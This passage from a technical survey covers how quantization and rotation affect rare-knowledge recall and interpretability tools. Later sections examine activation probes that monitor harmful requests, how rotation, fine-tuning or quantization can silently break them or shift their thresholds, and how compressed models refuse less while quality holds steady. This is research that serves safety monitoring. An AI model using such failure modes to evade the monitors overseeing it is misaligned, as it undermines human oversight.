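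Perplexity understates this damage because it averages over all tokens, and few of them depend on rare facts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, showed the same effect in training. They trained small transformers on invented biographies of nine equal-sized groups of people, with each group's biographies appearing 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The most frequent group made up half of the text. A model trained with 4-bit NVFP4 arithmetic had to see a fact 1.32 times as often as a 16-bit model to recall it equally well, though their losses differed by only 0.5 percent. Most of the gap remained when both models ran in 16 bits, so the low precision had slowed learning.

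Rounding only the weights can also damage rare knowledge. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh and Dadwhal (2026) tested models on 429 rare English words, using GGUF, a model format popular on home computers. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters could often still use a rare word from the prompt but not define it. Most models above about 3 billion parameters could still define the words.

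### Rotating in blocks

Some models get only part of the benefit of rotation because of their layer widths. QuaRot's code can build a Hadamard matrix only for certain widths, and 10 of the 42 popular open models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked have at least one layer with an unsupported width. In Qwen3-4B, that layer is the down-projection, whose input has 9,728 coordinates. A simple workaround is to divide the coordinates into 19 blocks of 512 and rotate each block separately.

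An outlier then spreads only within its own block. Sanjeet, Colbert and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization*, prove that after a Hadamard rotation in blocks of b coordinates, no value can exceed

max over blocks of (Σ_j |x_j| / √b)

where the sum covers one block. For example, an outlier of 1,000 adds about 11 to each coordinate when spread over 8,192 coordinates, but about 177 when spread over 32.

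In Qwen3-4B, the down-projection's input still had a crest factor of 7.0 after the block rotation, and rounding this input alone to 4 bits raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3. A Hadamard matrix for the full width can be built from one of size 76 and one of size 128, and using it lowered the crest factor to 3.85. With all inputs rounded and the clipping ratio tuned, switching from the block rotation to the full-width rotation lowered perplexity on a larger test set from 10.29 to 8.67. The TriviaQA loss fell from 0.112 to 0.060, averaged over three random versions of the rotation. The full-width rotation took about as long as the block rotation for batches of 256 tokens or more, but about 50 percent longer for a single token.

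The gain from a full-width rotation depends on how much of the outlier the blocks leave. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the crest factor from 4.8 to 4.0 and the TriviaQA loss from 0.038 to 0.018. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the crest factor was already 4.1 with blocks, and the full-width rotation made no measurable difference.

Deadzone error doesn't always harm retrieval. In the block-rotated layer, deleting only the deadzone values raised perplexity to 10.1 but didn't reduce accuracy at recalling one of 16 key-value pairs. Grid error alone raised perplexity less, to 8.0, but lowered that accuracy by 7.7 points.

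Another remedy is to reorder the coordinates before rotating them. Sanjeet and colleagues distribute the large values evenly among the blocks and build the new order into the weights, so reordering adds no computation when the model runs. With 4-bit integers and blocks of 16, it recovered up to 90 percent of the benefit of a full rotation in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 46 percent without reordering. Reordering can't help with a single dominant outlier, because some block has to contain it.

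Some systems deliberately rotate in small blocks. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) describes rotations in blocks of 16 or 32. The results for Qwen3-4B may not apply to MXFP4, because it doesn't use one scale for the whole token.

### Where the damage occurs

These experiments show which values rounding destroys, but they show less clearly where the model needed them. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu restored the original outputs of the 30 most important attention heads in rotated 4-bit models, they closed 59 to 74 percent of the retrieval gap in three models. But restoring one head at a time rarely helped, and keeping the 30 heads at 8 bits had no measurable effect on answering questions from memory. The damage to retrieval evidently passes through many heads together, and the location of the lost facts is still unknown.

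*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for lost facts in Llama 3.1 8B and three other models after rounding their weights with GPTQ, without rotation or activation rounding. The prompts were of the form "The capital of [X] is". At 4 bits, when a model failed a prompt it had originally answered correctly, the correct answer usually remained among its top five, and its feed-forward outputs still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero, more than 30 percent of the neurons' gate inputs changed sign, and the most active neurons were mostly different from those in the original model.

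The error's 50 main directions also overlapped more with those of the original activations at 2 bits than at 4. The overlap rose from about 0.3 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical, so the coarser rounding interfered much more directly with the signal. This resembles the contrast between rotated and unrotated activations, although here the cause is the number of bits in the weights. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68 percent of the answers lost at 4 bits. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the test used questions that the 4-bit model had failed, and almost any change to the rounding might fix some of them.

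In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead found the largest changes late in the network. They compared three common ways to round weights: GPTQ and bitsandbytes at 4 and 8 bits, and AWQ at 4 bits. They measured how much each neuron raised the probability of the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this contribution fell most in the last two layers. In Llama 3 8B, it fell in the middle and later layers and rose in the final ones. The damage could still start in the early layers, because errors there affect every layer after them. Most accuracy losses were modest, and they tended to be larger for the kinds of fact that the original model knew less reliably.

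Simple counts of neurons reveal little about what rounding destroys. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) used bitsandbytes to quantize models to 4 and 8 bits and counted "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share of dead neurons was 23.35 percent before rounding and 23.43 percent at 4 bits. The number of neurons with a strong influence on the output rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral 7B. A stable count of dead neurons doesn't show that the active ones still compute the same thing.

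Rounding can also damage parts of a model more than its output shows, because other components compensate. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of selected attention heads to 4 bits with one scale per output, using deliberately poor settings. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and they measured how much higher it scored the right name than the wrong one. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the ten rounded heads' contribution to this gap fell by 1.70, but the gap itself fell by only 0.54.

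Larger models compensated less. When Gupta and colleagues disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 from the score, the smallest model recovered all of it, but a 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. Good benchmark results after rounding are therefore weak evidence that a model's internal parts are intact, especially in small models.

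## What happens to probes, steering vectors and dictionaries when a model is rotated?

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders made for a model also work on a rotated copy of it if one rotates them too. In exact arithmetic, they then give the same results as before. Without this rotation, they fail almost completely, even though the model's output is unchanged.

### Converting the tools

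Where the original residual stream holds x, the rotated one holds xR. A probe with direction w and constant b becomes a probe with direction wR and the same b, because rotations preserve dot products:

(wR)·(xR) + b = w·x + b

A steering vector v becomes vR, with the same strength α:

xR + α(vR) = (x + αv)R

The right-hand side is the original model's steered activation, rotated. Every later block therefore computes what it would have computed in the steered original.

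A sparse autoencoder needs three changes:

W_enc → Rᵀ W_enc

W_dec → W_dec R

b_dec → b_dec R

With its bias b_enc unchanged, the encoder now computes σ((xR)(Rᵀ W_enc) + b_enc). Since RRᵀ = I, every feature is exactly as active as before. The function σ doesn't prevent this because it acts on the dictionary entries, which rotating the stream doesn't mix. The reconstruction becomes x̂R.

In the earlier four-dimensional example, the Hadamard matrix H turned (8, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3) into (4.2, 3.4, 4.3, 4.1). A probe along (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.5 on the original vector. Applying H to the probe converts it to ½(1, −1, 1, −1), which gives (4.2 − 3.4 + 4.3 − 4.1)/2 = 0.5 on the rotated vector. The unconverted probe would give 3.4 on the rotated vector.

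Probes and steering vectors follow the same rule only because R is orthogonal, which makes (R⁻¹)ᵀ equal to R. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 43 methods that change a model's coordinates before rounding, and some of them use scalings or other invertible matrices instead. If such a method replaces x with xT, a steering vector v becomes vT, but a probe w becomes w(T⁻¹)ᵀ. For example, if SmoothQuant divides a coordinate by 10, that entry of the steering vector must also be divided by 10, while that entry of the probe must be multiplied by 10. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives the general rule of undoing the change of coordinates before applying the old probe.

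### Using the old directions by mistake

A random rotation R sends w to a random direction, so the cosine between w and wR has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 coordinates. An unconverted steering vector therefore has only about 1/64 of its length along the intended direction, and the rest pushes the model in an arbitrary direction. An unconverted probe measures an unrelated direction, so its threshold is no longer valid.

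A rotation can leave a few directions unchanged, as the matrix H in the example does with (1, 1, 1, −1). A steering vector along that direction would still work. QuaRot's random sign flips make this very unlikely for any particular direction.

A model's text output doesn't show that a tool is misaligned, so researchers have to check whether a compressed model contains a rotation. Jokar examined released 4-bit models and found no rotation in the leading mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Some other official releases had SpinQuant rotations built in. In their research code, Sathyanarayanan and Xu applied the rotation just before rounding and undid it immediately afterwards. This leaves the stream in its original coordinates, so the old tools need no conversion.

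### Which measurements change

Researchers also take measurements inside the blocks, where different rotations apply. The table assumes a model with RMSNorm and all four of SpinQuant's rotations.

| Where one measures | What the rotated model holds |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, and whatever a block adds to it | the original times R1 |
| Input to a block, after normalization | the original without γ, times R1 |
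| Attention values, and each head's output before W_O | the original times R2 |
| Queries and keys before R3 | the same as the original |
| Queries and keys after R3, including cached keys | the original times R3 |
| Attention scores and weights | the same as the original |
| Neurons before R4 | the same as the original |
| Input to the down-projection, after R4 | the original times R4 |
| Token scores | the same as the original |

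A finding such as "this head attends to the previous token" or "this neuron responds to French" still holds in the rotated model, provided one reads the neuron before R4. Tools for head outputs need more bookkeeping because R2 can vary. Thrash and colleagues, for example, fit a separate R2 for every head in every layer.

Tools made for a block's normalized input need an extra step, because the scale γ has moved into the next matrix. The block's input is N(x) ⊙ γ in the original model and N(x)R1 in the rotated one. A probe w therefore becomes (w ⊙ γ)R1, and a steering vector v becomes (v / γ)R1, where the division is entry by entry.

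In models with LayerNorm, the conversion described earlier also removes the mean of every vector in the stream. The model doesn't need that mean, but a probe may have learned to use it, and converting the probe can't restore the lost information. A steering vector also needs its mean subtracted before the rotation, because the original LayerNorm would have ignored the mean but the RMSNorm that replaces it doesn't.

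Some methods don't use a single R1. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) gives each layer its own rotation, so a tool must be converted with the rotation for the layer where it is used. The method also approximates the conversion from one layer's coordinates to the next to save computation, so a converted tool may not match the original exactly, even before rounding.

### Methods tied to coordinates

Any method that refers to coordinates by number stops working after a rotation. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, coordinate 2533 has massive activations, and a researcher might set it to zero to see what it does. A Hadamard rotation spreads an activation of 2,600 across all 4,096 coordinates, contributing about 41 in magnitude to each. Setting the new coordinate 2533 to zero then removes only 1/4,096 of the original activation's energy.

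The original experiment is still possible in another form. If r is row 2533 of R, the following step removes exactly what zeroing the old coordinate removed:

x' ← x' − (x'·r) r

An ablation therefore carries over to the rotated model if it is described as removing a direction. A list of a concept's strongest coordinates, such as the sign patterns in *Bag of Dims*, is harder to translate. The list can't simply be renumbered, because the rotation R mixes the coordinates instead of reordering them.

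If a probe uses only a few coordinates, converting it to work on rotated activations preserves its scores but generally gives it a weight on every coordinate. Many probes are trained with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation doesn't change, so retraining on rotated activations gives the converted probe. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights favours probes with few nonzero weights. Rotation can change this sum, so retraining with this penalty can give a different probe. For example, the sum is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for its rotated version, ½(1, 1, 1, 1).

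Lee and Kondor tested this with probes that use products of pairs of coordinates. They applied 20 random changes of coordinates to a 64-dimensional space. A probe that could use all the products gave the same scores, to within about 10⁻¹¹, after it was converted to the new coordinates. A probe limited to 50 products chosen in the original coordinates had an R² of −18.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Their changes of coordinates also stretched the space, so a pure rotation might do less harm.

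Standardization is easier to overlook when converting a probe for a rotated model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) followed the common practice of subtracting each coordinate's mean μ_j and dividing by its standard deviation s_j before training probes. To convert such a probe, one first rewrites it for raw activations, with weights w_j/s_j and the constant b − Σ_j w_j μ_j/s_j, and then rotates the weights. Standardizing the rotated coordinates instead would give a different result, because rotation makes their standard deviations nearly equal.

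Standardization also affects comparisons between models. Tsatsos measured the cosine between the directions that separate unsafe from safe requests in a 7-billion-parameter model and its successors. On raw activations, the cosine varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, because a few huge coordinates dominated it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation fixed this, but that only works before a rotation.

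### Adding rounding error

A quantized model holds xR + ε, where ε is the rounding error, so the converted probe's score changes by (wR)·ε. Rotating the error back doesn't change its length, so rotation helps only by making ε smaller or more even when the rounding happens.

Suppose w has length 1 and the error is isotropic, meaning that it averages zero and has the same variance in every direction. The expected squared length of the error is then shared equally among d directions, and

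variance of the score error = |ε|² / d

With round-to-nearest and no clipping, each coordinate is off by at most s/2, where s is the step size. Thrash and colleagues use this to show that |ε|² is at most d s²/4, so the standard deviation of the score error is at most s/2. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, the standard deviation is s/√12, or about 0.29 s.

For a rotated vector with a root mean square of 1 and a crest factor of 3.8, the 4-bit step is 0.54 and the score error has a standard deviation of about 0.16. If a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the class averages are 2 apart, this error would lower its AUC from 0.921 to 0.919, so one isotropic rounding error of this size barely affects the probe.

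The result can be very different if the error is concentrated. Write w' for the converted probe wR. If the errors at different coordinates are independent and average zero, with variances σ_j², the score error has variance

Σ_j w'_j² σ_j²

If the whole error falls on one coordinate k, it has little effect on most probes but badly damages a few. A probe with no weight on k is unaffected, while one with a weight of 0.3 has an error variance of 0.09 |ε|², which is 369 times the isotropic value when d is 4,096. Averaged over all possible probe directions, the variance is still |ε|²/d.

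Neither formula covers errors that depend systematically on the activation. For example, the score loses the contribution of any coordinates in the deadzone. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also separate out the part of the error that lies along the activation, which only shrinks it. If all activations shrink by the same proportion, a probe still ranks them correctly, but a fixed threshold may be wrong. Correcting for the shrinkage was one of five attempts to repair or explain the damage, none of which worked.

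The isotropic formula is best treated as a baseline. In practice, quantized models usually round the inputs to their weight matrices rather than the residual stream itself, so errors pass through the weights, build up over many layers and may not stay isotropic. SAEs are also more sensitive to error than probes, because a small error can push a feature across the threshold below which σ sets it to zero.

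### Recovering an unknown rotation

Whoever rotated the model has R, or the random seed that generated it. If R isn't published, one can often recover it from the original model. The method is to run the same text through both models and stack the activations as the rows of two matrices, A for the original and B for the rotated model. One then looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

‖AR − B‖²

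where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

AᵀB = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

The first line is the singular value decomposition, which Muon also applies to gradients. Dropping Σ leaves the best-fitting rotation. Thrash and colleagues use the same formula to fit their quantization rotations.

If B is exactly AR, the formula recovers R as long as the activations span all d dimensions. That takes at least d tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of English for a model with 4,096 coordinates. With both sets of weights, one can compute R from the embedding tables, E and ER, without running the models. Rounding adds noise to the estimate, but using more tokens reduces it. If the remaining difference between AR and B is much larger than the rounding error, the two models differ by more than a rotation.

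### Models trained separately

Two models trained from different random starting points may represent similar things in different directions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that a single rotation accounts for most of the difference. The evidence comes from a tiny transformer trained on bracket sequences and nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 coordinates.

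McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia model, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. Without rotation, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third layer onward. A Procrustes rotation fitted on one batch of text raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. In the tiny model, the rotation brought the SAE to within 0.025 of its explained variance on the model it was trained on.

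But high explained variance doesn't show that the features match, because in the tiny model the SAE also explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A better test is whether the same features are active on the same tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44 after the rotation, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore recovers much of the correspondence, but the models aren't exact rotated copies of each other, which would give a correlation of 1.

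McCann also concludes that the rotation between two models is uniformly random. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

where tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation tr R is close to zero, which gives a distance of √(2 × 512) = 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. The angles through which R turns the space also matched those of random rotations. But moving every coordinate along by one place would pass both tests, and that isn't random at all. A separate comparison rules out a simple reordering of the coordinates. A few outlier coordinates could still correspond between models without noticeably affecting these averages.

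Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, which should leave matching dictionary entries nearly perpendicular. When each model had its own SAE, the typical entry had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with its best match in another model's dictionary, with no rotation applied. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders line up while the encoders don't, but both use the same stream coordinates, so a random rotation should misalign both. One possible explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same random values and moved little during training.

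The evidence on steering is weaker. McCann added three steering vectors from one Pythia model to others without rotating them, and they changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure used records only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the effect was reversed. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first but doesn't report testing this. Models with more than 10 billion parameters weren't tested either.

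Alpman and Altun (2026) tested probes more realistically in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moving them between six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four developers. They fitted each Procrustes map on 600 unlabelled sentences, so each map covers at most 599 dimensions and preserves lengths only within them. The table gives AUCs for the first four models, comparing a moved probe with one trained directly on the receiving model. Both probes use the difference between class averages.

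| What the probe detects | Moved probe | Probe trained on the receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in a dialogue dataset | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Difficult mathematics problems | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| True statements | 0.824 | 0.873 |
| Whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The last row depends on the receiving model's behaviour as well as the prompt. Models often differ in when they give in to a user, so even a perfectly converted probe would predict the original model's behaviour instead of the receiving model's.

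A probe moved from one model to another can work well even when its direction is far from that of the receiving model's own probe. For the mathematics problems, their cosine was only about 0.13, yet the moved probe kept about 95 percent of the above-chance AUC. More flexible maps matched the activations better than a rotation did but moved the probes less well. According to Alpman and Altun, such maps shrink directions along which activations vary little in ordinary text, and some of those directions matter to the probe. Probes based on class averages also moved better than logistic regression, which tends to rely on low-variance directions that match poorly between models. These problems don't arise with an exact rotation, which preserves every direction equally.

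In theory, two models' representations can also differ by more than a rotation. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models of the same width always give the same token scores, then under mild conditions their final hidden vectors are related by an invertible linear map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate. The proof covers only the last layer, and real models rarely agree exactly. When they used a fitted linear map to move five safety and sentiment probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, the sentiment probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.975 to 0.972, but the jailbreak probe's AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

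These probes only read activations. Alpman and Altun also tried putting converted activations or weights back into the receiving model, but this failed the criteria they had set in advance. Lee and Kondor cite earlier work that transferred steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family, so this kind of transfer may be easier between related models.

### Drift during training

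Further training changes a model's directions gradually. In McCann's comparison of an early and a final version of one Pythia model, the fitted rotation was at a distance of 16.8 from the identity matrix. By the formula above, the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its counterpart was about 0.72. The early version's SAE had an explained variance of 0.91 on the version it was trained on, but −0.86 on the final one. Applying the rotation raised the second figure to 0.73, still below the original 0.91. These results come from a single pair of versions at one layer.

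Probes can still work after a model's representations drift considerably. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

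In a simple geometric model, a probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between two classes when the direction separating them turns by an angle θ. That is 87 percent at 30 degrees and almost nothing near 90 degrees, which is roughly how far a random quantization rotation turns a direction. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was perpendicular to the probe and so couldn't affect its score.

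But a probe's AUC can stay stable even when its false positive rate at a fixed threshold changes. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the original models, and 38 to 68 percent in the reasoning models. An exact rotation would not have changed any of the scores or decisions.

Drift can also change how information is divided among an SAE's features. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two small models on their own output and compared them with copies trained on the same amount of real text. SAEs made for the starting models reconstructed activations less accurately with each round. Retraining the SAEs largely restored their accuracy, but in Pythia-160M, probes that used only the best one, two or five features still performed worse than in the comparison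 copies. Probes that used all the features recovered, so the information was still there but less concentrated in individual features.

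## Do probes and steering vectors from the original model work on a quantized one?

No formula can exactly convert a probe or steering vector for a quantized model, because rounding loses information and its errors depend on the input text. Only experiments can show how well the original probes and vectors still work. Nearly all such experiments so far have used quantizers that don't rotate the residual stream, so the researchers could apply the probes and vectors unchanged.

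Probes and steering vectors can fail independently on a quantized model. A probe still works if its scores for the two classes stay on the correct sides of the threshold. A steering vector still works if the later layers respond to it as they did before their weights were rounded.

### Probes on quantized models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The probes flagged harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording. Each probe read the residual stream at the prompt's last token in one of six layers. Duan then quantized or fine-tuned the models, left the probes unchanged, and measured how much their AUC changed.

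Duan used the bitsandbytes library to round both models to INT8 and to NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 levels suit normally distributed weights. For Qwen, Duan also tested GPTQ and AWQ, which round only the weights, and a version of SmoothQuant that rounds weights and activations to 8 bits. The table compares these with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, and QLoRA, which does the same on top of an NF4 model.

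| Change to the model | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant-style, 8 bits | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected how well the probes ranked prompts, while fine-tuning often made the rankings much worse. But the 840 quantization comparisons cover only 168 distinct combinations of model, layer, property and quantizer, because each combination has five probes trained on overlapping data. None of the quantizers rounded activations to fewer than 8 bits, the range where rotation matters most.

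Duan attributes the contrast to the fact that quantization aims to preserve a model's output and fine-tuning doesn't have to. That can't be the whole explanation, because a rotation preserves the output exactly and still makes unconverted probes useless. A more specific reason is that these quantizers keep the weights close to their original values in the original coordinates. Even SmoothQuant rescales only the inputs to the matrices, not the residual stream that the probes read.

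Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Probes retrained on the changed models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels by fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. For personal information, the repaired probes had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model.

### Changes in precision and batch size

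Even without quantization, a model's activations can differ slightly from one setup to another. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. That order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of texts the chip processes together.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested what this does to probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each setup combined a batch size of 4, 8 or 16 with a number format, either 32-bit floating point or one of the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16. Khatri trained 768 probes, each in one setup, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones or spam from ordinary text messages, then tested each probe in the other setups.

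When the probes were applied to the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and only 0.076 percent of individual predictions changed. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations by about 1.3 percent of their length. In float16 they moved about one eighth as much, which fits that format's three extra bits of precision (2³ = 8).

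Verdicts were less stable when the probes read text that the model had generated. By the 20th generated token, 2.8 percent of verdicts differed between setups, nearly always because the setups had generated different text. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical change can lead the model to select the other one and continue from there. After a change of batch size in bfloat16, 25 percent of texts had a different token at position 20. Where both setups had generated the same tokens, 0.15 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9 percent where the tokens differed.

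Most of these changes cancelled out in the overall accuracy. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed one way and 6,813 the other, so accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average. Anyone who replaces a model with a compressed version should compare individual verdicts as well as accuracy.

Khatri didn't test low-bit weights, which disturb activations more. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) quantized two 2-billion-parameter models with bitsandbytes and averaged the activations over each text. INT8 moved these average vectors by 2 to 3 percent of their length, and NF4 by 7 to 11 percent. A quantized model's output is therefore likely to diverge from the original's early on, and a probe used on generated tokens will then be applied to different text.

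The largest activations in Gemma 3 4B overflow float16. When Khatri recorded the model's activations in that format, every one from the middle of the network onwards was invalid and therefore unusable for probing.

### Does quantization turn the directions?

Another approach is to compute the same direction separately in the original and quantized models and compare the two. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) does this for the refusal direction, which is a chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones.

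In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the cosine between the original and quantized models' refusal directions was 0.996 with both LLM.int8() and AWQ. In Llama 3 8B, it was 0.99 with LLM.int8() and 0.994 with AWQ. Pruning, which set half of the weights to zero, gave cosines between 0.337 and 0.902. Removing each compressed model's own refusal direction made it comply with more harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantization preserves the original refusal mechanism.

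The paper's figures probably describe 8-bit models. It gives a compression rate of 50 percent for every method, which implies 8-bit weights if the original model is 16-bit, although AWQ normally uses 4 bits.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, objects that nobody can interpret such a cosine without knowing how much sampling error the directions contain. Even within one model, two sets of prompts give slightly different directions. Varshney derives the expected cosine between these directions and calls it the noise floor.

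Suppose there are n harmful and n harmless prompts, and the model has d coordinates. Within each class, every coordinate varies independently around its average with standard deviation σ. The true direction r is the difference between the two class averages, and its length is δ. Now split the prompts into two halves and estimate r from each half. An average over n/2 prompts has a variance of 2σ²/n at each coordinate, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 4σ²/n. The two estimates are

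r_a = r + e_a

r_b = r + e_b

where e_a and e_b are independent errors, each with an expected squared length of 4dσ²/n. On average the errors add nothing to the dot product of the two estimates, but they make both estimates longer:

mean of r_a·r_b = δ²

mean of |r_a|² = δ² + 4dσ²/n

Dividing the first line by the second gives the approximate cosine:

noise floor ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

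The number ρ measures how far apart the classes are. Varshney measured it at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found values between 33 and 61. With n = 89, ρ = 61.3 and d = 1,536, κ is 89 × 61.3² / 1,536, or about 218. The floor is then 1/(1 + 4/218) = 0.982. In simulations, the formula was accurate to within 0.0015.

Varshney then rounded this model's weights with a simulated quantizer that gives each group of weights its own scale and offset, and re-estimated the refusal direction from the same 89 prompts per class. At 8 bits, the cosine between the new and original directions was 0.9999, so the test detected no change. At 4 bits, the cosine was 0.9647, which corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees.

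Rounding errors in a 4-bit model vary from prompt to prompt, which might make its estimates noisier. To check this, Varshney measured the floor inside the 4-bit model by splitting the prompts in half 200 times. The average cosine between halves was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The measured 0.9647 is three standard deviations lower, so the direction does seem to have turned. The evidence is stronger than this comparison suggests, because using only half the prompts makes each estimate noisier and lowers the floor. For two independent sets of 89 prompts per class, the 4 in the formula becomes a 2 and the floor rises to 0.991.

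The objection is weaker against Chhabra and Khalili's result. Varshney says their paper doesn't report n, but the paper gives 128 prompts per class for finding the direction. Llama 2 has 4,096 coordinates. If its ρ is also 61.3, the floor is 0.967. If the classes are as far apart per coordinate as in Qwen, ρ is about 100 and the floor is 0.987. The reported 0.996 is above both floors.

Sampling error could also make the two directions look more alike than they are, since both come from the same prompts. If the estimates share all of their error and the true cosine is c, the measured cosine is about

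(c + 2/κ) / (1 + 2/κ)

With the lower value of ρ, κ is 117, so a measured cosine of 0.996 implies a true cosine of 0.9959. Sampling error can't hide a large change in direction unless the classes are much closer together in Llama 2 than in Qwen.

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found a similar pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed steering vectors for tone and for the length of the model's reasoning, separately at each precision. The cosine similarities between the quantized and original models' vectors were 0.989 to 0.998 with bitsandbytes INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 with NF4. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors rotated the most, by up to 19 degrees, and Gemma 2 9B's rotated the least.

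A 15-degree turn has little effect if nothing else changes. The old steering vector still has about 96 percent of its length along the new direction, and Tsatsos's probes kept their AUCs after larger turns in fine-tuned models.

But quantization can change a model's behaviour even when the corresponding direction barely changes. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found nine models compressed with AWQ, GPTQ or GGUF whose refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held steady. Yet in every AWQ and GPTQ model tested, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original.

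### Shifted scores and weakened signals

Products that use probes usually compare the probe's score with a fixed threshold to decide what to do. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds on validation data and weight false alarms most heavily. One of their designs has two thresholds. Very high or very low probe scores determine the outcome on their own, and a language model classifies the requests in between. If quantization shifted the scores, it would change the error rates and the number of requests sent to the more expensive language model.

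Such a shift doesn't change the AUC, because adding the same number to every score preserves their order. Suppose a probe's scores average 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. With a threshold of 0, the accuracy is 84 percent. If every score rises by 1.5, the AUC stays at 0.921, but the probe now flags 69 percent of harmless prompts instead of 16 percent, and accuracy falls to 65 percent. Raising the threshold to 1.5 restores the original error rates.

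Changing the threshold can't restore a probe's accuracy if quantization weakens the signal relative to the noise. If the class averages move to 0.5 and −0.5 while the standard deviation stays at 1, the classes overlap more, and no threshold gives an accuracy above 69 percent. Retraining the probe might help if other directions carry the same information.

Varshney compared the two problems on artificial data with 64 coordinates.

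| Change | AUC | Accuracy with the old threshold | Accuracy with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 |
| Signal multiplied by 0.6 | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
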